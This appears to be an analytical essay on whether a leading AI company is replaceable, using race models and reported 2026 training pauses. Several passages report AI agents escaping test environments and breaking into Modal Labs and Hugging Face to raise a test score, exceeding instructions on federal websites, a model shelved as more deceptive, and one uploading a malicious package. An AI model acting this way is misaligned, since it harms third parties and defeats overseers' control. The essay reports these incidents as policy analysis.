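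If Anthropic gave up its compute at SpaceX, SpaceX would have a strong reason to rent it to someone else. It now earns more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, as Udinmwen reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026), and it has sidelined some of its own AI projects. Google would have first use of any capacity Anthropic gave up there, and it competes directly with Anthropic.

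How much compute a leader frees also depends on which work it cancels. Epoch AI found that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so the final training run of a new model takes up a minority of it. If a leader cancels only one such run, it frees relatively little compute and will probably use the chips for its own experiments. Giving up its experiments as well would free a lot of the compute that rivals' researchers are short of.

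### How much faster would the runner-up go?

Researchers who arrive without chips may not help much. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that every employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers thought this 900-fold increase in mental work would speed up progress by only 2 to 20 times. Most thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit, and one said experiments were already queuing for compute.

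One can use their answers for a very rough estimate of what a smaller increase would do. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of the amount of research labour, a 2- to 20-fold gain from 900 times the labour implies a power between 0.10 and 0.44. Suppose a leader dissolves and its staff divide equally between two rivals of the same size. Each rival then has 1.5 times as many researchers as before, and its pace rises by a factor of between

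1.5^0.10 ≈ 1.04 and 1.5^0.44 ≈ 1.20.

If the leader is three months ahead and 24 months from the target, the delay disappears if the runner-up speeds up by 12.5%, which is about the middle of this range. The gain should be larger if the rivals also divide the leader's chips, so a full dissolution could plausibly leave no delay. But the interviews date from March 2024, before the first reasoning models, and the researchers were very unsure of their answers. The calculation also assumes that everyone joins one of the two rivals, that newcomers are as useful as they were at the leader, and that a company can grow its staff by half without confusion.

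### Customers and money

The leader's customers would bring its rivals revenue to fund future research. In the short run, though, they might slow research down, because the rivals would need chips to serve them. Anthropic's shortage shows how quickly demand can outrun supply. If the leader withdrew its models overnight, the runner-up would have to turn new customers away, raise prices or take chips from its own experiments. It could avoid this only if it got the leader's chips at the same time.

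The leader's future spending might matter more than its current customers. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic plans to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over the next ten years. If Anthropic dissolved, cloud companies would have to find other buyers for the capacity they had expected to sell to it. Some might build less. Rivals would then gain existing chips, but the industry as a whole would have fewer later. A leader that paused for a few months would probably keep its contracts, and the construction would continue.

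### Models that do research

Rivals can hire the leader's staff and rent its chips, but they can't get its best model. If that model does much of the research, the leader keeps an advantage even when staff leave. The leader could then become harder to replace as AI improves, even if its researchers can still change employers as easily as before.

By the spring of 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code and getting better at the harder parts of the work. Anthropic reported in June that Claude had succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, as judged by another copy of Claude, up 50 percentage points in six months. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years.

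However, a company speeds up less than its fastest part does. Anthropic found that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, and that staff had far more new ideas than the company could pursue. An increase in code per engineer may therefore lead to a much smaller increase in how fast models improve.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure that pace directly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimated speedup ranges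 from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

Even the lower figure would matter a great deal if rivals had no similar help. If the leader moved 1.4 times as fast as a runner-up three months behind it, the runner-up would reach the leader's 24-month target nearly 14 months after the leader did. This calculation assumes that the runner-up's use of AI doesn't improve, which is unlikely because OpenAI and Google also have strong internal models.

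In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it knows useful things its rivals don't. If it dissolved, its staff would take some of that knowledge with them, and the runner-up would speed up. Most of the knowledge would stay inside if Anthropic stopped development but kept its staff.

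Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to the work, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed it. If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, a leader could pull away from rivals that were only slightly behind when the process began.

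Google's experience gives a reason for doubt. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Google was then only about two and a half months behind the top models on the Epoch index. If AI was speeding up rivals' research much more than Google's, either the difference was too recent to have produced a large gap or Google was making up for it in other ways, such as by using more compute.

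The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kavukcuoglu meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both accounts can be true if AI was maintaining a pace that would otherwise have slowed, or if it began to help more in the weeks between them. The October finding is better evidence because it came from a formal assessment rather than an interview about the company's success.

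### Could a follower use the leader's model?

One objection to the idea that automated research protects a leader is that every model the leader releases is also a research tool for its competitors. Suppose a company uses its sixth model to build its seventh, and the seventh to build its eighth. When it sells access to the eighth, a rival can use that model to help build a ninth. The rival skips the expense of developing the seventh and eighth, and may even finish the ninth first.

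The leader can respond by releasing weaker or more specialised models, by limiting how much outsiders can use them, or by keeping its best model to itself for a while, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected AI to speed up research more at companies with more compute, because they can run more copies of the best models. It thought these gains were noticeable at most at the time, but could widen the gap between companies within a few years even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

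A ban on use by competitors is harder to enforce. After Anthropic cut off xAI's access to Claude, xAI engineers kept using it through personal accounts and an intermediary until at least mid-May 2026, 虎嗅网 reported. SpaceX began renting chips to Anthropic that same month. Access to Claude did not keep xAI near the front, though xAI had so few researchers left that it may not have been able to use Claude well.

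The effect of a pause on rivals therefore depends partly on whether the leader keeps selling its models. If it withdraws them, rivals whose researchers relied on them will slow down until they have equally good tools. If the company dissolves, it can sell the weights of its internal models, and the buyer would gain an advantage that no rival could get by hiring the leader's staff. The company could prevent this by deleting the weights first, but its shareholders and creditors would have good reason to object.

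## Would rivals slow down or speed up if the leader held back?

Even if the leader kept all its staff, chips and customers while it held back, its rivals could still react. They watch the leader when they decide how much to spend on research, how long to test their models and when to release them.

If the leader held back, a rival that had expected to stay second however hard it tried might speed up because it now had a chance of taking first place. Or it might slow down because it felt less pressure to keep up, and spend longer on tests it had been rushing. It might also slow down because it took the leader's decision as a warning. The leader sees how the most capable models behave before anyone else does, so if it stops because of something it has seen, its rivals can expect to see the same thing a few months later. Recruits, customers and governments may also begin to expect the same caution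 from every developer.

### A race with two steps

Economists worked out the first two effects in the 1980s, in models of firms racing for a patent. In one of the best known, *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987) by Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro, two firms compete for a prize that goes only to the first to complete two steps of research. A firm that works harder is likely to complete its current step sooner, but each extra bit of speed costs more than the last. Grossman and Shapiro found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder if the follower catches up.

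A version with made-up numbers shows why. Let the prize be worth 1. Each firm chooses an effort x, which is its rate of success per year at its current step, and pays x²/2 a year for it. Both firms discount the future at 10% a year. A firm's best effort is then

x = (value of its position after the step) − (value of its position now).

Solving this for each position gives the following efforts.

| Situation | Leader's effort | Follower's effort |
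|---|---|---|
| Both firms two steps from the prize | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Leader one step away, follower two | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Both firms one step away | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Leader has quit for good, follower two steps away | 0 | 0.27 |
| Leader pauses one step away until the follower draws level | 0 | 0.17 |

In the ordinary race, the follower's position is worth 0.05 and would be worth 0.30 if it drew level, so its effort is the difference, 0.25. If the leader quits for good, being one step from the prize is worth 0.64, since nobody else can take it. But the value of the follower's current position also rises, to 0.37, because it can now take its time. Its effort therefore increases by only 9%.

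If the leader only pauses until the follower catches up, catching up is worth the same 0.30 to the follower as before. The follower can't lose in the meantime, so it has less reason to hurry and cuts its effort by a third. A follower that would have closed the gap in three months now takes about four and a half.

The model thus predicts a small speed-up if the leader leaves and a slowdown if it waits. But the slowdown ends once the firms are level, and each then works almost three times as hard as the follower did at the start. The leader can avoid this by resuming work while it is still ahead.

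Unlike these firms, AI companies earn money along the way, copy one another, and gain a lot even from second place. They also may not be able to work much harder. To speed up, a company that already uses every chip it can get would have to take chips away from its customers or test its models less.

### When the race itself is dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model AI development in which teams go faster by neglecting safety and a disaster hurts everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found competition makes disaster more likely, and that knowing too much about a rival's progress can do the same. The second finding is a problem for a company that wants to set an example by slowing down, because announcing a delay helps rivals judge when they could overtake it.

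Roussel and colleagues modeled when a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant work) would be in a country's own interest. Their players are two states, but the same arithmetic works for two companies. Each player decides once whether to race or pause. A player that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure from surveys of experts, while one that pauses and wins has no such risk.

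Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. A loss of control costs both players C. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If only one player races, it gains 0.15 on the other, in the same units as Δ.

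For the replaceability claim, the important part is how the player behind responds. When the frontrunner pauses, the laggard does better to pause as well if

C > (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1.

When the frontrunner races, the laggard should pause only if

C > (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × P − 1.

The table gives both thresholds for a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1).

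| Frontrunner's lead (Δ) | Frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice | C above which the laggard pauses if the frontrunner pauses | C above which the laggard pauses even if the frontrunner races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With a lead of 0.2, a laggard does whatever the frontrunner does if it thinks losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good. If it thinks losing control would be only twice as bad, it races whether or not the frontrunner pauses. A frontrunner with that same view of the danger would still pause, because it is likely to win anyway. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion", in which a responsible frontrunner holds back and the laggard tries to overtake it.

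The main result is that if both players think a loss of control would be bad enough (a high C), each prefers to pause out of self-interest. At lower values of C, two evenly matched players may both prefer a joint pause but race because neither trusts the other. At the lowest values, they race regardless. The laggard is more willing to pause when second place is more valuable (a lower W). If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the laggard's threshold for joining a pause at a lead of 0.2 drops from 3.6 to 2.2. Greater uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also lowers the thresholds.

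A credible warning from the leader would work by raising the laggard's estimate of C. Roussel and colleagues think estimates of C have been rising since 2023, citing open letters, polls and the network of government AI safety institutes. But these are better evidence of what the public and governments think than of what companies think.

The model's assumptions also favor pausing. A frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 that pauses while its rival races still wins 62% of the time, because pausing sets it back by only 0.15. A halt of a year or more would set an AI company back much further if its rivals are a few months behind. The model also has only two players and one decision. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would make pausing less attractive, which matters for AI because the leader has at least two close rivals. They expect that in a longer game, pausing would make sense until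 a little more safety is worth less than getting ahead of the rival.

### Could restraint persuade a rival?

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that an actor that refrains from racing makes its opponents "substantially less likely to race". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. The paper is mostly about states, and it gives two reasons for this claim.

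First, racing can convince opponents that they must race to protect themselves, or that mutual restraint is impossible when it isn't. Second, an actor that is not racing can do other things to stop its opponent, such as negotiating an agreement that both sides can check or threatening retaliation.

They illustrate the stakes with a table of payoffs. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Racing is never worse than restraint in this table, though it isn't always better, as it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Against an opponent that races, a side gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, and against one that doesn't, it gets 3 either way. So the argument works only if restraint changes what the opponent does.

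We can work out how large that change must be. Suppose the opponent races with probability p if you race and q if you refrain. Racing then pays 3 − 2p on average and refraining pays 3 − 3q, so refraining is better when

q < 2p/3.

Restraint has to cut the chance that the opponent races by more than a third, for example from 90% to below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum meant their numbers only as a ranking, so the exact fraction isn't important, but a small effect on the opponent would not be enough.

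One objection is that some opponents will race whatever anyone else does. In that case, most of the danger exists anyway, and holding back mainly raises the chance that the opponent gains a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no real actor is certain to race, and that in 2025 a race to AGI had not yet begun, since talent still moved freely between companies and governments were investing relatively little. They don't say what to do against an opponent that is certain to race.

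That answer is less convincing for AI companies in 2026. They were already racing, so one company's restraint would have to lead all of its close rivals to slow down. Even one that kept its pace would limit the delay.

AI companies learn about one another's decisions within days and hire from the same pool of people. Amodei's account of the race to the top relies on this. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but suspects that some candidates praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false idea of how much it matters in recruiting. The method also works better for practices that are easy to adopt. A company can copy a testing procedure to win over a recruit,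 but it would need a stronger reason to halt a training run.

### OpenAI's first pause

The agents whose escape OpenAI disclosed on July 21 broke into Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that they were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first breach he had felt "viscerally".

On August 18 OpenAI gave more detail about the training pause that followed. According to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), the company had paused model testing for two weeks, was adding AI systems to monitor the agents it tested, and was slowing development while it rebuilt its research and training systems. Some of its largest planned training runs were still on hold. OpenAI did not tell Reuters when the slowdown had started, so its length is unknown. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some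 AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) also described a pause in only some of the training.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra around the start of September, so the slowdown did not stop it from finishing and selling a model that was already far along. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 by then, but it is unlikely to have made that model in response to OpenAI's pause, because only about six weeks had passed since the disclosure and pretraining alone can take three months.

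The break-in by OpenAI's agents had a clearer effect on a rival. Amodei wrote in September that it had convinced him the industry needed to slow down, according to 凤凰网. But he might have reached the same view even if OpenAI had disclosed the break-in and carried on training.

### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on September 12. Berkowitz lists the replies. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work.

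In an interview published the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a share sale gives up or at least postpones money, so this was a costlier signal than a post online. But the delay doesn't slow research, and could even speed it up if the company spends less time on investors.

The heads of four rival companies were willing to endorse slowing down together, but their replies committed nobody to a date or a speed. Berkowitz wanted to see whether the companies would agree on what "slow" meant and then follow through.

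David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down on their own. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect the companies already in the lead. Sacks wanted the threat of lawsuits over harmful products to discipline AI companies, and opposed a system of government approval, as Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He also thought fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

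Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, similarly argued on Fox News on September 20 that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can stop without being forced to. Two days later, ChinaTechNews' *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) included the complaint that each company "is still building what it says it fears".

Sacks and Kratsios are right that a company can stop without a law, but their remarks don't address what rivals would do next. The administration's position made rivals less likely to slow down. President Trump said later that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. A company that stopped alone could not count on the government to restrain the others.

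One part of Amodei's plan, the use of outside evaluators, did spread. By the end of November Anthropic had brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture, as it had promised, and Amodei could point out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry. This is reasonable evidence that a practice can move from one company towards its rivals, though evaluators working in a rival's offices would be stronger evidence than an accord's recommendation. A company also gives up much less by bringing in evaluators than by halting training.

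### A second pause and a shelved model

On September 25, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models. Hours earlier, it had said it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one, agents found developer access keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another, they took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

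The evaluator Transluce said that agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents had escaped from a secure test environment again the weekend before, despite the improvements OpenAI made after July.

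OpenAI said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged. If a company pauses whenever it finds a problem and resumes once it has fixed it, rivals have little reason to think that it is about to give up its lead.

Three days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

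Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have held back the record score among public models, though it did not lower the frontier, since the model already existed. If Astra would have beaten October's top score of 169 on the Epoch index, customers and rivals had to wait for a model that good until at least November, when Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October, but its partners already had the model two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, so Google must have built it before knowing that OpenAI would leave a gap. Anthropic might have timed the release of Fable 5.2 with OpenAI's trouble in mind, but it is very unlikely to have trained the model from scratch in the roughly six weeks after the news.

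### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next frontier Claude model in November 2026, but in an essay on November 30, Amodei delayed the run until January. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that push the frontier to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). That is about 2% of the 5,567 people who listed Anthropic as their employer in July, but presumably a much larger share of the teams they left.

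Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next frontier model until January but continuing the rest of its research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Lifland therefore expects the delay to hold back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. According to Lotz, Amodei presents the 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

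Anthropic had earlier postponed the general release of some new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the systems that detect dangerous requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei describes both steps in the essay, as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The limit on staff is more likely to have slowed the frontier, because it kept a research tool from some of the people who build the next model.

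Amodei says the delay could grow if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. Johnson also took him to be suggesting that Anthropic would not stay paused while competitors passed it, and that he hoped to nudge them towards a larger halt. If rivals believe that the delay could grow and that Anthropic would resume rather than be passed, they are in much the same position as the follower whose rival pauses only until the follower catches up. They gain little by rushing, because Anthropic would then start racing again. But if they expect Anthropic to resume in January whatever they do, they have no reason to change their plans.

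The day after the announcement, Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether anyone else would do the same. A company could respond with a statement within hours, as three leading figures did in September, but a change of pace would take months to appear in finished models.

### Did any rival change its pace?

The table sets each decision beside the company's position at the time and what its rivals did next.

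| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | Its position at the time | What rivals did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI: some training, and testing for two weeks | Slightly behind Anthropic | Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 by early September |
| September 25 | OpenAI: training of its latest models | Roughly level with Anthropic | Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October |
| September 28 (reported) | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Roughly level with Anthropic | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November |
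| November 30 (announced) | Anthropic: pretraining until January; research use of new models for 14 days | Probably in front | Too early to see in finished models |

OpenAI's pauses are poor tests of what happens when a leader holds back, because OpenAI was not clearly leading. Judging by public models, it had almost no lead, so even a complete halt would probably have caused little or no delay. Anthropic's decision in November is the first of these cases in which the company holding back was probably ahead.

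One rival, Anthropic, visibly sped up in the autumn. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI assistance, which Anthropic would have had whether or not OpenAI paused. This explanation is more convincing than the possibility that OpenAI's troubles encouraged Anthropic to push harder. Google's October assessment found no significant acceleration at the company.

Anthropic's own delay came about two months after OpenAI's second pause, but this is weak evidence that a rival slows down when OpenAI does. Both companies had the same reasons for concern, so they may have slowed down independently. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta had also escaped test environments during the year, and Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software.

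There is more evidence about how a pause affects the company that pauses. OpenAI was about three weeks behind Anthropic on the Epoch index in mid-August and level with it in October, even though it had put some of its largest training runs on hold. Evidently, a short pause need not make a company fall behind. The pause may still set OpenAI back later, since a run it postponed in August might not have produced a public model until 2027.

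None of this measures how much the pauses delayed progress at the frontier, because we can't observe where it would have been without them. The next best evidence would be rivals' internal plans. If Google had scheduled a training run for February before it learned of Anthropic's delay, and then moved it to December or April, that would be direct evidence of a response. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could see such a schedule, but they would need the company's permission to publish it.

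## Can a developer coherently make both claims?

A company can say that it leads the field and that little would change if it alone stopped, as long as it gives up the strongest form of one of these claims. It might accept that stopping would cause a short delay. It might say that stopping would change who leads, or that it does more good by staying in the lead and setting an example. Or it might claim only to be one of several leaders. All four positions are consistent, but each requires the company to defend a further claim.

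### A real lead, but a short one

If a developer with a three-month lead stops for good and the runner-up advances at the leader's old pace, the frontier reaches each later level of capability three months late. Whether that counts as "little" depends on how much time the world needs. Amodei wrote in September that spending "even an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Three months is between an eighth and a quarter of that time.

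Amodei doesn't quantify "greatly". Suppose, for illustration, that an extra year would halve the risk, and that each extra month removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. A delay of d years would then multiply the risk by 0.5^d, so three months would cut it by 1 − 0.5^0.25, or about 16%. If halving the risk takes two years instead, three months would cut it by about 8%.

| Delay at the frontier | Share of one extra year | Share of two extra years | Cut in risk if one year halves it | Cut in risk if two years halve it |
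|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 6 weeks | 12% | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| 3 months | 25% | 12.5% | 16% | 8% |
| 4 months | 33% | 17% | 21% | 11% |

The top row is roughly Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's delayed training run, and the other rows show what a leader might achieve by stopping all its frontier work. On these assumptions, a company with a three-month lead could remove between a twelfth and a sixth of the risk on its own. That isn't negligible, though it may be small compared with what a joint slowdown would achieve.

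The table may overstate the benefit of one company stopping alone. When Amodei writes about an extra year, he means one in which all the leading companies work on alignment. If one company stops alone, its own staff and outside researchers can use the time for safety work, but its rivals spend those months catching up. Some safety projects also take a year, and three months of work on them is of no use.

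But a few months look more valuable given Amodei's own worries. In the same essay, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Three months is a quarter to a half of that time.

Small effects can also matter a great deal when the stakes are large. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that it is a mistake to ignore tiny chances or benefits when they affect very many people. A nuclear engineer, for example, shouldn't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. By the same arithmetic, cutting the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by a tenth of a percentage point saves a million lives on average. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes, describes a related mistake called a "size illusion", in which someone notices that a donation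 won't end a famine and wrongly concludes that it won't make a significant difference to anyone.

The company can reply that short delays do great harm too. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and a few months' delay to new medicines would leave many families in that position. This is a serious argument about whether the extra months would be worth having, but a company that relies on it has accepted that stopping would make a difference.

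### Someone less careful would lead

Anthropic gave a different reason in its 2026 safety policy. If one developer paused to make its systems safer while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research. On this view, other developers could replace the leader's capabilities but not its contribution to safety, so the leader can consistently be proud of its lead and think that giving it up would do no good.

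British politicians have used a similar argument to defend arms sales to Saudi Arabia. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* develops it to argue that taking another supplier's place can be permissible, even laudable. The justification depends on who the other supplier is, so an AI company that makes this argument has to show that the developer that would replace it is less careful.

The developer next in line to lead may not be the one with the weakest protections. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google were the developers closest to Anthropic. OpenAI had paused some of its training twice and shelved a model that fell short in alignment tests. A commenter on *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a forum post from June 2026, was more worried about xAI (now SpaceXAI), because METR had not evaluated the models xAI released after Grok 4. But in August 2026, SpaceXAI was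 more than five months behind the leader, and several companies were between them.

Also, a pause changes who leads only if it lasts longer than the lead. A company that is three months ahead can stop for six weeks and still be six weeks ahead when it resumes, unless its rivals speed up. The argument about less careful rivals therefore applies to long pauses and shutdowns, but not to short pauses by a company with a comfortable lead.

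With the same illustrative numbers, if the leader stops permanently, the runner-up builds the dangerous system three months later, which gives the world more time to prepare. If one extra year would halve the risk, three months would remove 16% of it. It would therefore be better for the leader to build the system only if its version would be more than 16% less risky than the runner-up's. The threshold is lower if the world makes poor use of the three months.

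That comparison overstates the case for the leader in one respect, because if the leader carries on, the runner-up still reaches the same level three months later, and the world then has two such systems. Being first helps only if the leader uses those months to protect people from the system that comes next. Amodei thinks well-directed AI will be one of the best defences against carelessly built AI. But he denies that the race to the top is about finishing a safe system before someone else finishes an unsafe one, and puts more weight on the leader's influence over how its rivals behave.

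The June forum post raises a deeper objection, which is that it doesn't matter who is in front. If a sufficiently smart AI can solve alignment, any leader will manage it, since no company wants to lose control of its own systems. If alignment is extremely hard, even the most careful company will fail.

The obvious reply is that alignment may be moderately hard, so a careful company would succeed where a careless one would fail. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe something like this, namely that excellent engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards far too low for superintelligence. Nobody knows how wide this middle range of difficulty is, or therefore how much it matters which company leads.

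It is also hard to establish which company is the most careful. At most one company can be more careful than all its competitors, but Felstead (2026) suggests in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each might believe it is and so conclude that it should keep going.

Evaluators who work inside the companies could help settle the question, but Karpf doubts that they would be independent enough. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Bank supervisors have some power because governments require banks to admit them. Karpf compares evaluators without that backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed. These concerns are a good reason to want evaluators whom the company neither pays nor can dismiss. The evaluators would also need to run the same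 tests at every company, because a report on Anthropic alone cannot show that Anthropic is safer than OpenAI.

### Why would rivals copy safety practices but not restraint?

Amodei argues that good practices spread because recruits, customers and journalists reward them, and because companies can adopt one another's published safety methods. A leader has more influence over other companies' practices than a follower, so it might do more good by staying in front than by stopping. But if rivals copy a leader's good behaviour, they might also copy its decision to stop.

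The best answer is that a leading developer can consistently expect rivals to copy a good testing procedure but not a halt in training, because their incentives differ in the two cases. A rival without the procedure may lose recruits and customers, and might need only some staff time to copy it. If the leader halts training, however, a rival that keeps going gains customers and perhaps first place, while one that also halts could lose months of progress.

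However, the same reasoning implies that rivals might copy restraint if it required little sacrifice. Waiting two weeks before using a new model for research is a much smaller sacrifice than a year-long halt. If the race to the top works as Amodei describes, recruits who admire such a wait should be able to push other companies to adopt it. The sacrifice involved explains why a leader would not expect others to join a long shutdown, but it is no reason to dismiss every act of restraint by a single company.

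There is some evidence that restraint spreads. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported on September 2 that Anthropic had become the second leading lab to reveal a temporary pause in some of its advanced training, two weeks after OpenAI gave details of its own pause. Anthropic might have followed OpenAI's example, or both companies might have been reacting to the same danger.

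The same doubt applies to safety practices. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach points out that similar safety frameworks at rival companies don't prove that Anthropic caused a race to the top, because shared pressure from regulators could also explain them. A company that takes credit for its rivals' safety frameworks should consider that its pauses might influence those rivals too.

The June forum post describes how a pause by one company might spread. Anthropic would stop capabilities work for three months, put everything it has into safety, let outsiders check, and ask other companies to join. The author expects this to put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because Altman and Hassabis have both suggested they would stop if the others did. The author also argues that restraint has already influenced politics. After Anthropic withheld Mythos, Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's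 information security agency, called for a German AI safety institute.

One respondent calls such a pause a one-time, irreversible move with a very low chance of leading to a global pause. "Irreversible" seems too strong for a three-month pause, since the company could resume work, but a second announcement would probably attract less attention. In a separate discussion of a fictional Anthropic pause, a commenter argued that the company would persuade nobody unless it published the evidence that had frightened it. That seems right, because a rival has more reason to stop if it can see that its own next model may have the same fault.

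Leading by example also has a drawback, as Amodei acknowledges, because being ahead accelerates the field. In a 2023 forum exchange, one critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had already brought powerful AI forward by three to five months, mostly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. The other participant replied that releasing a product a few months early doesn't bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. If the critic was right, Anthropic had brought powerful AI forward by about the length of a typical lead in 2026.

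### Each is replaceable, but all together are not

A company might instead say that it is one of several leaders, and that the field would slow down if they all stopped, but not if only one did. This is a case of *overdetermination*, in which several causes are each enough on their own to produce an outcome.

Suppose three developers are each 24 months from some target, and a fourth is a year behind them. All four move at the same pace, and none learns from the others.

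| Leading developers that stop | Months until someone reaches the target | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0 |
| One | 24 | 0 |
| Two | 24 | 0 |
| All three | 36 | 12 |

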